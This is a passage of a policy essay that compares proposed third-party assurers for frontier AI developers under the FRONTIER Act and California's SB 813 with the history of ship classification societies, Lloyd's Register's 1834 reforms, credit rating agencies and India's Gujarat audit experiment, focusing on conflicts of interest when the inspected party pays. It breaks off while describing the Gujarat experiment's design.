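# Industry-paid certifiers for frontier AI and the record of ship classification societies

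## How ships are classed and what AI assurers are asked to do

A classification society is a private body that writes technical rules for ships, surveys ships against them and certifies those that comply. Marine insurers in London began the practice in the 1760s because they wanted an independent view of the vessels they insured. Today the shipowner chooses the society and pays its fees, while insurers, cargo interests and governments rely on the result. In 2026 American lawmakers took up a similar arrangement for artificial intelligence. A bill in Congress would require the companies that train the most capable AI models to hire outside bodies to examine their safety, and a new California law sets up a voluntary version. Both raise an old question from shipping about how far outsiders can trust an inspector hired by the party it inspects.

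### One ship and the parties around it

A shipowner ordering a new ship can choose which classification society will class it. More than 50 organisations offer some form of classification, but the members of the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) class over 90 percent of the commercial tonnage in international trade. According to IACS's *Classification societies*, the society first reviews the design plans against its rules. Its surveyors then visit the yard to check that the ship matches the approved plans, inspect the factories that supply the steel, castings, engines and generators, and attend the sea trials. If they are satisfied, the society issues a certificate at the request of the builder or owner, and the ship is "in class".

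The rules cover the strength of the hull and the essential machinery, chiefly propulsion, steering and power generation. They generally do not cover the number and qualifications of the crew, spare parts, life-saving appliances or how the ship handles. Early surveyors graded hulls on a scale of five letters, whereas a modern ship is either in class or not.

The certificate runs for five years, provided that the owner presents the ship for a fixed programme of surveys.

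| Survey | When | What the surveyor does |
|---|---|---|
| Annual | Within three months either side of each anniversary of the certificate | Inspects hull, machinery and equipment in general and witnesses some tests; a few hours to a few days |
| Intermediate | From three months before the second anniversary to three months after the third | Makes further checks on the structure, with thickness measurements and dry-docking for some ships |
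| Bottom | Twice in five years, at most 36 months apart | Examines the outside of the hull, in dry dock or afloat |
| Special, or class renewal | Every five years | Examines structure and machinery extensively, often with ultrasonic measurement of the plating; up to several weeks |

The surveys become more rigorous as the ship ages, but they still cover only a sample of the structure. A surveyor may board the ship only once in twelve months, and IACS acknowledges that nobody expects the surveyor to inspect all of it. Guidelines direct the surveyor to the places where corrosion, stress or fatigue are most likely. For everything else, the society depends on the owner, who must report damage without delay.

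Suppose the ship has a badly corroded ballast tank in its tenth year. If the loss of metal exceeds the allowable limits and threatens the strength or watertightness of the hull, the owner must repair the tank promptly. If the surveyor judges that a temporary repair will hold, the society imposes a "condition of class", a requirement to do specified work by a specified date. The condition lets the society object to the defect while the ship goes on trading.

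An owner who lets the date pass without an agreed postponement faces suspension of class, which is automatic for a missed periodic survey. In IACS's example, a certificate has an anniversary on 15 April, and the owner can have the annual survey done at any time from 16 January to 15 July. If the survey isn't done by then, the ship is out of class until it is. When a suspension has lasted more than six months, the society withdraws class. It informs the owner and the flag state, informs the insurers if they ask, and publishes the withdrawal on its website and in Equasis, a shipping database. According to IACS, societies record survey dates but do not systematically monitor them, so some time can pass between the event that justifies suspension and the decision to suspend.

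Other parties also have reasons to follow the ship's status. An insurer wants to know what it is covering. A charterer, the company that hires the ship to carry a cargo, often makes a separate check called vetting, which oil companies devised to help them choose tankers. According to IACS's *The Respective Roles of Classification Societies and Vetting Agencies*, vetting concerns the crew's performance and the ship's fitness for a given cargo or voyage, and it draws on class records, including any conditions of class. An open condition can therefore count against the ship when a charterer is choosing one, so the owner has a reason to dislike even a mild condition. Officers of the port state, the country whose harbour the ship enters, can also board, inspect and detain a foreign ship.

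### Two certificates and one surveyor

The class certificate is a private matter between the society and its client. A ship on international voyages also needs statutory certificates, which are required by international conventions. The flag state, in this case Liberia, is responsible for them. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a flag state must exercise effective control over the ships that fly its flag. Other conventions, agreed through the International Maritime Organization (IMO), set requirements for structure and stability, pollution control, accident prevention, and the means of containing a fire or flood and evacuating people.

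IMO's *Surveys, Verifications and Certification* explains that government officers, nominated surveyors or "recognised organisations" may survey a flag state's ships. The recognised organisation is typically a classification society. Many flag states delegate because they lack the technical experience, staff or worldwide presence to survey their fleets themselves. Each state decides how much to delegate. In most cases the society may order repairs on the state's behalf and withdraw the statutory certificate if the owner does not make them.

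The law also links the two kinds of certificate. SOLAS, the main convention on safety at sea, requires ships to meet the structural, mechanical and electrical rules of a recognised society, or equally safe national standards. A hull survey for class can therefore also serve as the statutory survey, and societies try to do both on the same visit. If a ship loses class, the flag state generally invalidates the statutory certificates for its construction and equipment. IACS says its members generally do no statutory work on ships they do not class, except for safety-management and security certificates. An owner who moves to another society therefore usually also changes who inspects the ship for the government.

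### What a certificate does not promise

A society that issues a class certificate attests that the ship complies with the society's own published rules. IACS stresses that this does not warrant safety, fitness for purpose or seaworthiness, because the society does not control how people crew, operate and maintain the ship between surveys. If a ship leaves its special survey in good order and is loaded badly the next week, its hull can break even though the certificate contained no error.

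IACS is more confident when it compares class with vetting, writing that a valid certificate "assures the structural integrity of a vessel". The two statements are compatible if the second covers only the structure and assumes that the owner maintains the ship, a condition IACS states elsewhere in the same comparison. But a charterer could easily read more assurance into the certificate than the society is willing to give.

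### The counterparts in AI

The shipowner's counterpart in AI is the frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. It usually both builds and operates its models. The classification society's counterpart is the AI assurer, any outside body that tests, audits or certifies the developer's models or safety practices. One proposed type is the independent verification organization (IVO), a private assurer that holds a government licence or designation.

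Governments are still deciding how to license independent verification organizations (IVOs) and whether to make developers use them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to license IVOs. Every "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would have to retain one. The bill went to committee on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). California's law, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), directs a state agency to set criteria for designating IVOs by the start of 2028 but does not require developers to use one. In Illinois, large frontier developers must undergo annual outside audits from 2028, but the statute names no body to designate the auditors, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification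 Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026).

Those who would rely on the findings include business customers, insurers and investors. Kalkar and colleagues stress that companies using AI tools built by others need evidence about those tools in their own setting but rarely have the developer's information. The public is in a weaker position still. Unlike cargo owners, who can pick another ship, people harmed by a misused model may never have dealt with its developer. AI also has no settled equivalent yet of the port state, which inspects ships that it has neither registered nor certified.

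### Evaluation, audit and certificate

Discussions of AI assurance often conflate evaluations and audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for anything that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. The most common kind tests a model, for example to see whether it gives useful help to someone trying to make a pathogen. An audit, as the paper defines it, is a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, which a qualified party carries out to assure others that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. An auditor might ask whether the pathogen test took place before release, who saw the result and whether anyone had the authority to delay the launch.

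A certificate is a statement, for others to rely on, that a system or company has met a specified standard. Evaluations can provide evidence for an audit, and an audit can lead to a certificate, but many evaluations end with a number and many audits with a list of recommendations. On a ship, measuring the thickness of a plate is an evaluation, reviewing the owner's safety-management system is an audit, and the class certificate is the document an insurer asks to see.

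The FRONTIER Act provides for two separate examinations. Once a year, an auditor would report on whether a large developer had substantially complied with its own published safety framework. For the very large developers, an IVO would also judge whether the framework, and the governance and safeguards around it, were adequate. The difference matters because a developer could pass the compliance audit by fully following a weak framework.

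Adequacy is harder to certify than the thickness of steel, which a ship surveyor can measure with an ultrasonic gauge. The bill's test is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, defined by reference to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The IVO would report at least every six months, listing deficiencies and recommending corrections, which resembles a condition of class. It could not halt a model itself. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that if an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the risk to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend or restrict the model.

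The limit that IACS places on its certificates matters more for AI. Steel corrodes over years, so annual surveys can track it, but developers constantly change their models and the surrounding software. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. Kalkar and colleagues propose limiting each finding to a particular version and use, with a new review when either changes.

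### Credible assurance

A certificate is worth having only if the assurer could have refused it. The rest of this report uses "credible assurance" to mean a certificate that the assurer would probably have refused if the system had been unsafe, and that outsiders have good reason to believe it would have refused. Refusal includes withholding the certificate until the developer fixes the problem. A strict surveyor may hardly ever turn a ship away because its clients make their repairs, so a low rate of outright refusals doesn't prove that a surveyor is lenient.

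A hypothetical example shows why the first half of the definition matters. Suppose 10 of 100 systems are unsafe, and the assurer passes all 90 safe ones. If it catches eight of the unsafe systems, two of the 92 it certifies are unsafe, or about 2 percent. If it catches only one, nine of the 99 it certifies are unsafe, or about 9 percent, compared with 10 percent without inspection. In that case, readers learn almost nothing from the certificate about whether a system is safe.

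The second half of the definition is needed because strict and lax assurers issue identical documents. Outsiders need another way to tell them apart, such as a published record of findings or a second inspector who is independent of the developer. The closest thing to a published scale is the four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor can rule out material deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the first level and consider the top two not yet feasible. They treat independence as a separate requirement because the scale grades only how much an auditor has been able to check, and an auditor who checks a great deal may still hesitate to give a client bad news.

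Lawmakers have dealt with part of the payment problem. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer pay its compliance auditor but not make the fee depend on the result, and SB 813 applies the same rule to IVOs, at reasonable market rates. Under both rules, the developer still chooses its assurer, and the assurer still hopes to be hired again. Shipowners have long chosen their classification societies, which also hope to be rehired. Can a certifier that the developer chooses and pays provide credible assurance, and if so, under what conditions?

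## What independence requires, and how Lloyd's Register lost and regained it

Payment is only one way for an interested party to influence an inspector. A shipowner who pays the surveyor nothing can still sit on the committee that writes the rules, and a surveyor on a fixed salary may own a share in the ship. It helps to divide independence into five parts:

- who pays the inspecting body, and who pays the individual inspector;
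- who appoints the inspector and can dismiss him;
- who governs the inspecting body, which includes writing its rules and settling disputed cases;
- who sees the findings;
- whether individual inspectors have a personal stake in the result, such as shares in the ship or gifts from its owner.

These parts can vary separately. A government agency could choose an AI assurer and bill the developer, who could not replace the assurer. Customers could pay for an inspection but let the developer choose the inspector. Lloyd's Register, the oldest classification society, is a useful test case because it changed most of these arrangements in 1834. Before then, its money came mainly from people who relied on its grades.

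### A register paid for by its readers

London merchants and marine insurers (underwriters) founded Lloyd's Register in 1760 at Edward Lloyd's coffee house. The insurance market now called Lloyd's of London grew out of the same coffee house but is a separate organisation. According to Lloyd's Register, subscriptions to an annual Register Book, begun in 1764, paid for surveyors to examine and grade ships. Each ship received a letter for its hull and a number for its equipment, and "A1" was the best grade. *The "A1" Reputation of the Lloyd's Register of Shipping*, a University of Oxford case study in business history, adds that builders paid nothing for inclusion.

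The underwriters, who stood to lose from an inaccurate grade, paid for the grading, which seems to be what a critic of industry-paid inspection would want. They also governed the society, holding almost all of the 11 seats on its committee, and its first chairman, John Julius Angerstein, had chaired the insurance market. At first only members of that market could have the book, called the Green Book for the colour of its cover, and the society fined subscribers who showed it to anyone else. A shipowner might therefore pay more for insurance because of a grade he was not allowed to read.

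Underwriters had good reason to want accurate grades. They used the book to catch owners and builders who lied about a ship's age, construction or repairs, and an underwriter who trusted a grade that was too high could lose heavily when the ship sank. A grade that was too low would have cost him less, because it gave him grounds to charge a higher premium. If insurers came to oversee AI developers, they might also have more to lose from overly generous grades than from harsh ones.

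In 1797 the society changed its rules so that a ship built in London could stay in the first class for 13 years, but an identical ship from another British port could stay for only eight. Yards outside London built more than 40 percent of new British ships that year, and the rules ranked even Canadian ships above theirs. *The Humber Outport*, Wright's (2024) doctoral thesis on Lloyd's Register in Hull, describes a system based entirely on a ship's age and place of building. An owner in a northern port could not gain the extra five years by maintaining his ship well.

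The rule may not have been simple favouritism, since Thames yards may have built longer-lasting ships. The committee's reasons are probably lost. *The Lloyd's Register Archive*, by Wilcox, Phillipson and colleagues, reports that the society's early administrative records have disappeared, reputedly in the fire that destroyed London's Royal Exchange in 1838. Even if the grades were well founded, owners outside London would have had trouble trusting them, because they had almost no voice on the committee and little access to the book.

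### Two books and fewer subscribers

Shipowners and merchants responded in 1799 by starting their own register, soon known as the Red Book. In its preface, they complained that the older society's committee had changed the rules without consulting subscribers at large. In 1800 the Green Book had 233 subscribers and the Red Book 125. By 1833 those numbers had fallen to 163 and 75, a combined loss of a third.

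The Red Book soon listed more ships than its rival, although most ships appeared in both. The underwriters withdrew some of their less contentious changes, and in 1810 they cut their subscription to match the shipowners'. In 1829 they raised it from eight guineas to ten (a guinea was £1.05) and admitted an average loss of £500 over the previous 20 years. By 1833 the underwriters had £1,000 left, and the shipowners were keeping the Red Book going with their own money.

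The University of Oxford case study concludes that competition made both books less accurate. Readers suspected each side of grading ships for political reasons, and the two societies put their energy into the quarrel instead of fixing standards that varied from port to port. The subscription figures are better evidence of lost confidence than of lost accuracy. Establishing a loss of accuracy would require comparing grades with wrecks. The figures do show that the rivalry left both books weaker, with two organisations depending on a shrinking pool of subscribers.

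The shipowners' control did not obviously make the Red Book lenient. Using its yearly summary tables, Wilcox and colleagues found that the share of ships in the first class fell gradually between 1809 and 1833. That is weak evidence of strictness, because first-class status expired after a fixed term and an ageing fleet would have produced the same decline. The term ranged from 12 years for a ship of Indian teak to four for one of Nova Scotian fir. The term also depended on where the ship was built, so the owners' book kept the criterion that had caused the quarrel.

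### Who paid the surveyors

A rival explanation for the decline is that neither society supervised its surveyors properly. John Marshall, a shipowner with roots in Hull, led the campaign for reform, and in December 1823 he told a meeting of shipowners that some surveyors should never have held the job. A committee of inquiry followed, with members from London and the main provincial ports, and reported in February 1826. Wright quotes its finding that surveyors received inadequate salaries and depended for most of their income on "the very parties whose conduct they are designed to control". Surveyors outside London also had no set rules and largely decided ships' grades themselves.

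Subscribers paid for the book, but this finding means that much of the surveyors' income came from the people whose ships they inspected. The society may still have charged nothing for inclusion, since these fees went straight to the surveyor. An owner could have influenced the report on his ship without a seat on the committee, because he was paying the surveyor who wrote it.

A rule made by the committee in London caused the split of 1799. Even an honest surveyor would have had to apply it, so poor supervision cannot explain the split. Poor supervision is a better explanation for the later decline. Underwriters did not control the Red Book, yet critics found the same faults in its surveying as in the Green Book's, and it lost 40 percent of its subscribers between 1800 and 1833, while the Green Book lost 30 percent. Most likely, one-sided governance caused the split, and careless surveying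 and the rivalry itself then kept both books from recovering.

On either explanation, impartiality was not guaranteed just because the certificate's users paid for it. Subscribers funded both books throughout these years, yet one group of users controlled the Green Book's rules, and surveyors took money from the people they inspected.

### The settlement of 1834

By 1833 the two societies were close to bankruptcy and began to negotiate. They merged the following year as Lloyd's Register of British and Foreign Shipping, under a committee of eight merchants, eight underwriters and eight shipowners, so no group could outvote the other two. Underwriters could be expected to resist generous grades and shipowners to resist harsh ones, while merchants needed ships that would deliver their cargo. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *19th century Register Books* explains that the new society's surveyors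 had to re-examine existing ships before the register would list their full details.

The new register had 721 subscribers in 1834, three times as many as the two old ones together in 1833. Renewed trust was probably only part of the reason, because an ordinary subscription now cost three guineas, compared with ten for the Green Book. Income from subscribers grew far less than their number. The 721 subscribers brought in about 2,160 guineas, whereas the Green Book's last 163 would have brought in 1,630.

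The society dismissed all the old surveyors and invited them to apply again. In January 1834 it forbade surveyors to take any fee or reward for their own benefit, on pain of dismissal, and barred them from having an interest in any ship they surveyed. It paid the Principal Surveyor £500 a year, about as much as a doctor or lawyer earned. The 13 full-time surveyors in the ports averaged £150 to £200, at a time when a skilled worker in the city earned about £50.

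Local surveyors also lost the final say over a ship's class. They now sent their reports to London, where staff checked them and a committee assigned the class. From 1840, a Visitation Committee of senior figures toured the ports to inspect the surveyors' work and the local shipyards.

The case study adds that the society often moved surveyors from port to port so they would not grow too close to local builders. But Jones (2023), in *Local knowledge, global change*, found from the society's employment records that most of the first surveyors stayed in the port where they started, often their home town, and that regular moves began only around 1850. Henry Boolds had a typical career under the later policy. He joined in London in 1855 on £150 a year, moved to Newcastle, Greenock, North Shields and Newcastle again, and ended on £700.

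Other safeguards also took time to work. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Lists of Surveyors* shows that only 13 of the 63 surveyors in 1834 were "exclusive", meaning they worked for nobody else. The other 50 could take outside work, and the surveyor at Portsmouth kept trading as a coal merchant. Jones also found the will of William Cuming, the surveyor at Plymouth, who left shares in ships to his wife in 1840 despite the ban.

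Shipowners had a say in choosing some of the surveyors who would inspect their ships. In April 1834 Lloyd's Register asked shipowners in Hull for their opinion of its list of candidates for the port. They returned six names, and according to Wright the society appointed two surveyors from among them. It also consulted the shipping communities of Liverpool and Sunderland.

Shipowners could not stop the society from dismissing a surveyor, as those in Dundee discovered in 1855. The society had decided to replace David Crighton, its part-time surveyor there for 21 years, with someone who had the skills of a modern shipwright. More than 50 owners met to defend him, insisted that he had never taken a bribe, and sent a delegation to London. The committee still replaced him with an exclusive surveyor on £300 a year. Crighton may well have been honest, but the committee's power to overrule the owners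 mattered because an inspector whose clients can save his job has a reason to please them.

Confidence in the society returned. It issued 271 certificates in 1837 and 1,206 in 1842, and the General Shipowners' Society praised its impartiality. The record deserves some caution because, as Wright points out, all four of the main histories of Lloyd's Register came from the society or people connected with it. The 1934 history softened a criticism made in the 1884 one. The reforms also came close together, alongside a large price cut and the end of the rivalry, so the recovery does not show which of these changes mattered most.

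### From subscribers' money to owners' money

It is unclear when the society came to be paid by shipowners. Wilcox and colleagues report that the records of its finance sub-committee no longer exist. The change was probably gradual. In its early years the new society lived on subscriptions and on fees for its other services. The rule of January 1834 suggests how survey fees could have become a larger part of its income. It stopped surveyors from keeping the fees but left the society free to charge them. Owners had been paying surveyors for years, and the society could now collect that money and use it to pay salaries.

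A rough calculation shows why subscriptions were not enough. In 1834 the 721 subscribers at three guineas, together with four London insurance companies that agreed to pay 100 guineas each, would have provided about £2,700. The Principal Surveyor and the 13 port surveyors cost between £2,450 and £3,100 at the salaries given above, and the society also had to pay its part-time surveyors, clerks and printer. The Original Record's *Owners of British and Foreign Merchantmen plying from British Ports* mentions £1,000 from the Lloyd's insurers towards the new system of surveyors. Even so, the society was so short of money at Christmas 1836 that its chairman, Thomas Chapman, topped up the staff's wages himself.

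The gap was likely to widen as the society grew. Every additional ship meant more work for surveyors, whose number rose from 63 in 1834 to 360 in 1914, but a subscriber paid for one book however many ships it listed. Owners had more and more reasons to want their ships classed. Ships built to the society's rules had lower premiums and less frequent inspections, and many countries came to exempt classed ships from government inspection. Charging the owner for each survey put the cost on someone who wanted it done. By 1896, according to that year's Lloyd's Register, owners, masters and agents also had to give notice when a periodic survey was due.

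A dispute in the 1870s suggests that the society could still refuse the owners who used its services. Well-built ships were sinking because their owners overloaded them. In 1874 the society began requiring ships to have a minimum freeboard (the height of the deck above the waterline) to stay in the register. Its formula required three inches of freeboard for every foot of depth in the hold, which reduced how much cargo a ship could carry. The owners of one steamer sued in 1878 after the society suspended their ship's class, and they lost. The judge held that "the chief duty of the Association is not to shipowners, but to the public".

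This is a single case, and the society was in a strong position. By 1888 it classed 58 percent of the world's shipping capacity, so it could not have depended much on any one owner's fees. Parliament made the freeboard rule law in 1890, so owners could no longer avoid it by giving up their ships' classification.

### Who owns the societies now

Since July 2012 Lloyd's Register has been a limited company whose shares belong to a registered charity, the Lloyd's Register Foundation. Among the other large societies, the American Bureau of Shipping is a non-profit organisation, Norway's DNV is owned by a foundation, and Bureau Veritas is listed on the Paris stock exchange. All four charge for their surveys, so ownership affects who receives any profit more than where the money comes from.

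A society may also sell other services to the shipowners who pay for its surveys. Lloyd's Register now describes itself as a trusted adviser to the maritime industry. It invested in a supplier of fleet-management software in 2017 and in 2022 bought OneOcean, which helps ships comply with safety and environmental rules. A shipowner who buys advice and software as well as surveys can take more business elsewhere if he dislikes a surveyor's finding.

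Charitable ownership gives Lloyd's Register some protection, because no outside investor can press it to put profit before strictness. But Lloyd's Register still needs to keep its customers, as it did with the balanced committee and salaried surveyors of 1834. Researchers have since used experiments with paid auditors to test whether that need changes what an inspector reports.

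## Does payment by the inspected party bias the inspection?

The argument that a paying client biases its inspector has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The client can replace the certifier.
2. A harsh report makes the client more likely to do so.
3. Losing the client's fees hurts the certifier.
4. Outsiders seldom discover that a certifier has approved something it should have refused.
5. Certifiers' reports therefore lean towards the client.

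Payment by the inspected party can bias an inspection only if that party also chooses the certifier, and switching certifiers benefits the client only if another would be more lenient. If every classification society would order the same new plating, a shipowner who switched societies would pay for a second survey and get the same repair bill.

The third premise is true of the organisation but not always of the person who writes the report. Langohr (2010), in *Credit Rating Agencies*, describes how the firms that grade bonds try to keep their analysts' interests separate from the firm's. Analysts get no reward for bringing in business, and those who move to a rival do not take clients with them. But the separation is incomplete, because bonuses also depend on the whole firm's performance and the managers who set the grading methods know where its revenue comes from.

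Whether the fourth premise holds depends on what the certifier inspects. A ship with thin plating may sail for years, and if it sinks in a storm, the evidence is lost with it. Bond ratings are even harder to check because a rating is an estimate of the chance of default. One default among highly rated bonds proves little, and Langohr notes that only large samples, followed over time, show whether the ratings were accurate.

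If all four premises hold, reports can favour the client without anyone taking a bribe. A surveyor can accept a temporary repair or interpret an ambiguous measurement generously, and may be able to defend each decision individually.

### The reputation reply

Certifiers reply that clients wouldn't pay for a certificate that nobody trusted. Shipowners have their ships classed partly because insurers then charge them less. If insurers stopped trusting a society, its certificates would lose their value to all its clients, including those with sound ships. A society that passes a bad ship to keep one client's fee therefore risks losing the fees from all its other clients.

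Credit rating agencies have relied heavily on this defence, and their history resembles that of Lloyd's Register. Investors originally paid for the ratings by subscribing to the agencies' publications, which were easy to copy. After the American railroad Penn Central defaulted on $82 million of short-term debt in 1970, lenders became nervous about other borrowers, and sound companies became willing to pay for a rating to reassure them. By 1987, according to Langohr, bond issuers supplied nearly 80 percent of the revenue of Standard & Poor's, one of the largest agencies.

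Langohr thinks it can work for bond issuers to pay the agencies that rate them. Most issuers need a rating to sell bonds, so they have little bargaining power, and the agencies charge most of them by a published price list. Fixed prices leave fewer chances to trade a better rating for a higher fee. Langohr adds that the market for complex securities had no simple public price list, and believes this helped standards there to slip. *Rating Agencies* (Cole and Cooley, 2014) goes further, with a model in which reputation ensures that ratings reflect sound assessments even though issuers pay for them.

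The reply is that a certifier loses more by damaging its reputation than by losing a client. Whether that is true depends on the size of each loss, which a simple model can compare.

### A simple model

Suppose a certifier finds that a client's system is unsafe and must decide whether to approve it anyway. Let *p* be the chance that outsiders would discover the false approval, and *L* what the discovery would cost the certifier in lost business and any legal damages. Let *q* be the extra chance of losing the client if the certifier refuses, and *V* the value of that client's future fees. Honesty pays when

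*p* × *L* > *q* × *V*.

The table applies this to two certifiers with the same total income. All the figures are invented.

| | 500 small clients | Five large clients |
|---|---|---|
| Future fees from each client (*V*) | $1 million | $100 million |
| Future fees from all clients | $500 million | $500 million |
| Extra chance of losing the client by refusing (*q*) | 40% | 40% |
| Expected cost of refusing (*q* × *V*) | $0.4 million | $40 million |
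| Cost of exposure (*L*), half of all future fees | $250 million | $250 million |
| Chance of exposure (*p*) | 2% | 2% |
| Expected cost of a false approval (*p* × *L*) | $5 million | $5 million |
| Chance of exposure above which honesty pays | 0.16% | 16% |

The certifier with 500 clients should refuse, because a false approval would cost it, on average, more than 12 times as much as an honest refusal. For the certifier with five clients, refusing would cost eight times as much as a false approval, so it should approve if it cares only about money. Refusing would cost it less only if the chance of exposure were above 16 percent, compared with 0.16 percent for the larger certifier.

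A 2 percent chance of exposure is not especially low. The defect has to cause a visible failure, and investigators then have to establish that the certifier knew about the defect. If the chance of a failure is 10 percent and investigators would establish this in 20 percent of such cases, the chance of exposure is 2 percent.

Higher fees would not help, because doubling both certifiers' prices would double what each could lose from exposure and from a client's departure. A certifier's incentive to go easy on a client depends on that client's share of its income. A certifier with hundreds of small clients and one large client that supplies a fifth of its revenue has the same reason to go easy on the large client as the five-client certifier does.

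Delay weakens the incentive to be honest, because the client can leave this year while exposure may come much later. If exposure took ten years and the certifier discounted future losses at 7 percent a year, the $250 million loss would be worth about $127 million today, and the five-client certifier would do better to refuse only if the chance of exposure were above 31 percent. The incentive is stronger when the client has nowhere else to go. If refusal raised the chance of losing the client by only 4 percentage points, the expected cost of refusing would fall from $40 million to $4 million, and even the five-client certifier would do better to refuse.

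The model leaves out professional pride and concern for the people a bad system might hurt, both of which favour honesty. It also leaves out new clients who might come because they have heard the certifier is lenient. Frontier AI has only a few developers large enough to be major clients, so an assurer that specialised in them would be more like the certifier with five clients.

### When reputation is enough

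Economists developed more elaborate versions of this comparison after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Banks had pooled mortgages and other loans and sold slices of the pools as securities. According to *Credit rating industry*, a survey of the theory by Jeon and Lovo (2013), roughly 60 percent of these securities worldwide were rated AAA, the top grade, compared with less than 1 percent of corporate bonds. Moody's, one of the rating agencies, later had to downgrade more than 36,000 of the slices.

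Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, model an agency that privately receives a good or bad signal about an investment. It reports a grade to the issuer, who decides whether to pay for it and publish it. No issuer pays to publish a bad grade, so an honest bad report always loses the fee (*q* is 100 percent, in the terms used above). If the agency gives a good grade despite a bad signal and the investment defaults, investors can tell that it lied and ignore it from then on.

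The agency therefore inflates the grade when its fee exceeds *e* × *d* × *R*, where *e* is the accuracy of its signal, *d* the chance that a bad investment defaults and *R* the value of its reputation. With invented figures of 90 percent, 20 percent and $10 million, it stays honest for any fee below $1.8 million. The model assumes that investors can always recognise the lie after a default, which Bolton and colleagues admit is somewhat extreme. If investors recognised it only half the time, that limit would fall to $900,000.

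Some investors in the model understand the agency's incentives, while others take its grades at face value. The more trusting investors there are, the more an issuer can earn from an inflated grade and the more it will pay for one. Bolton and colleagues conclude that inflation is more likely in a boom, when fewer investors check the grades themselves and fewer defaults expose bad ones. It is also more likely for issuers that bring large deals or repeat business, as in the five-client problem.

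Competition doesn't necessarily help. With two agencies, an issuer can collect two grades and publish only the better one. Bolton and colleagues find that two honest agencies can serve the market worse than one honest agency, because issuers use this selective publication to mislead trusting investors. Two honest agencies still serve the market better than one that inflates its grades.

Bolton and colleagues propose that issuers pay before they know the grade, that agencies be required to publish every grade an issuer has paid for, and that regulators oversee the agencies' methods, since an agency that has already been paid has less reason to work hard. The bans on result-dependent fees in the FRONTIER Act and SB 813 resemble the upfront payment. But Bolton and colleagues acknowledge that an issuer and an agency that deal with each other repeatedly could recreate the old incentive.

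*Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) finds that reputation can discipline a rating agency only if enough of the agency's income comes from sources other than rating complex products. When complex products become a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lax, and it always inflates its ratings once its reputation is good enough. Jeon and Lovo explain why. The more investors trust an agency, the more it can charge for a high grade, and eventually it earns more by selling high grades than by protecting its reputation. *Rating the raters* also reports that the share of subprime mortgage securities rated AAA by the three main agencies rose over the eight years before the paper was written. That fits its model, although a rising share alone doesn't show that the grades were wrong.

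On this account, an AI assurer with a large business outside AI assurance would be more trustworthy than a specialist, because it would have more to lose. That holds only if the other business depends on the same reputation and comes from different clients. The advice and software that Lloyd's Register sells to shipowners do not meet the second condition, because it also surveys those shipowners' vessels.

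Jeon and Lovo draw from this literature four conditions under which reputation can produce honest ratings:

- a high grade does not earn a much larger fee than a low one;
- the agency's private information is fairly reliable;
- the agency is not too desperate to make a name for itself;
- issuers do not already regard the agency as too strict.

The second condition matters because an agency that doubts its own tests has an incentive to report what everyone already expects, which is the guess most likely to look right later. The third comes from Jeon and Lovo's own work on newcomers. An agency that gives an honest bad grade may stop the project from going ahead, leaving no outcome to prove the agency right. A new AI assurer would have the same difficulty. If it persuaded a developer to hold back a dangerous model, no disaster would follow, and critics could say that none would have happened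 anyway.

The last condition makes sense because a certifier has a reputation with two audiences. Investors want a strict agency, while issuers with weak projects avoid one. Jeon and Lovo describe a model in which an agency becomes known as lenient among issuers but keeps the trust of investors, because only issuers can compare its grades with what they know about their own projects.

The crisis also showed that a certifier exposed for poor work may lose less than the argument from reputation implies. Jeon and Lovo observe that the large rating agencies stayed very powerful after their reputations collapsed. Banking and investment rules required ratings from approved agencies, so issuers had to keep buying them. A law that requires AI developers to hire a licensed assurer could protect bad assurers in the same way, unless the government is willing to revoke licences.

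Evidence from the ratings market mostly points towards bias. In one study that Bolton and colleagues cite, mortgage securities from large issuers lost more value than those from small issuers during the boom of 2004–2006. Jeon and Lovo describe another study that compared two divisions of the same agency. The division that graded new securities made more generous assumptions than the one that monitored them afterwards, which had less of a conflict of interest. In one exception, Standard & Poor's applied stricter standards than the established agency when it began to rate insurance companies. Nobody assigned issuers to agencies at random in any of these cases, so differences between the issuers or the securities may explain part of the pattern.

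### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomized experiment run with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The High Court had set up a system of private environmental audits there in 1996. Factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire and pay an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator.

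The court had foreseen the conflict of interest. Auditors had to be qualified and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 factories a year, and a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. The regulator could decertify an auditor who filed inaccurate reports and void that auditor's reports on other factories. A factory that filed no report risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

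These rules had little effect. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use and reviewed them only briefly. A proper audit of a typical textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, but factories reported paying 24,000 on average. Auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300). At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

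The experiment covered all 473 factories that were subject to these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half carried on as before. For the others, Duflo and colleagues changed the system for two years, 2009 and 2010:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the assignment.
- They paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
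- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of such a "backcheck" but not which readings it would cover.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

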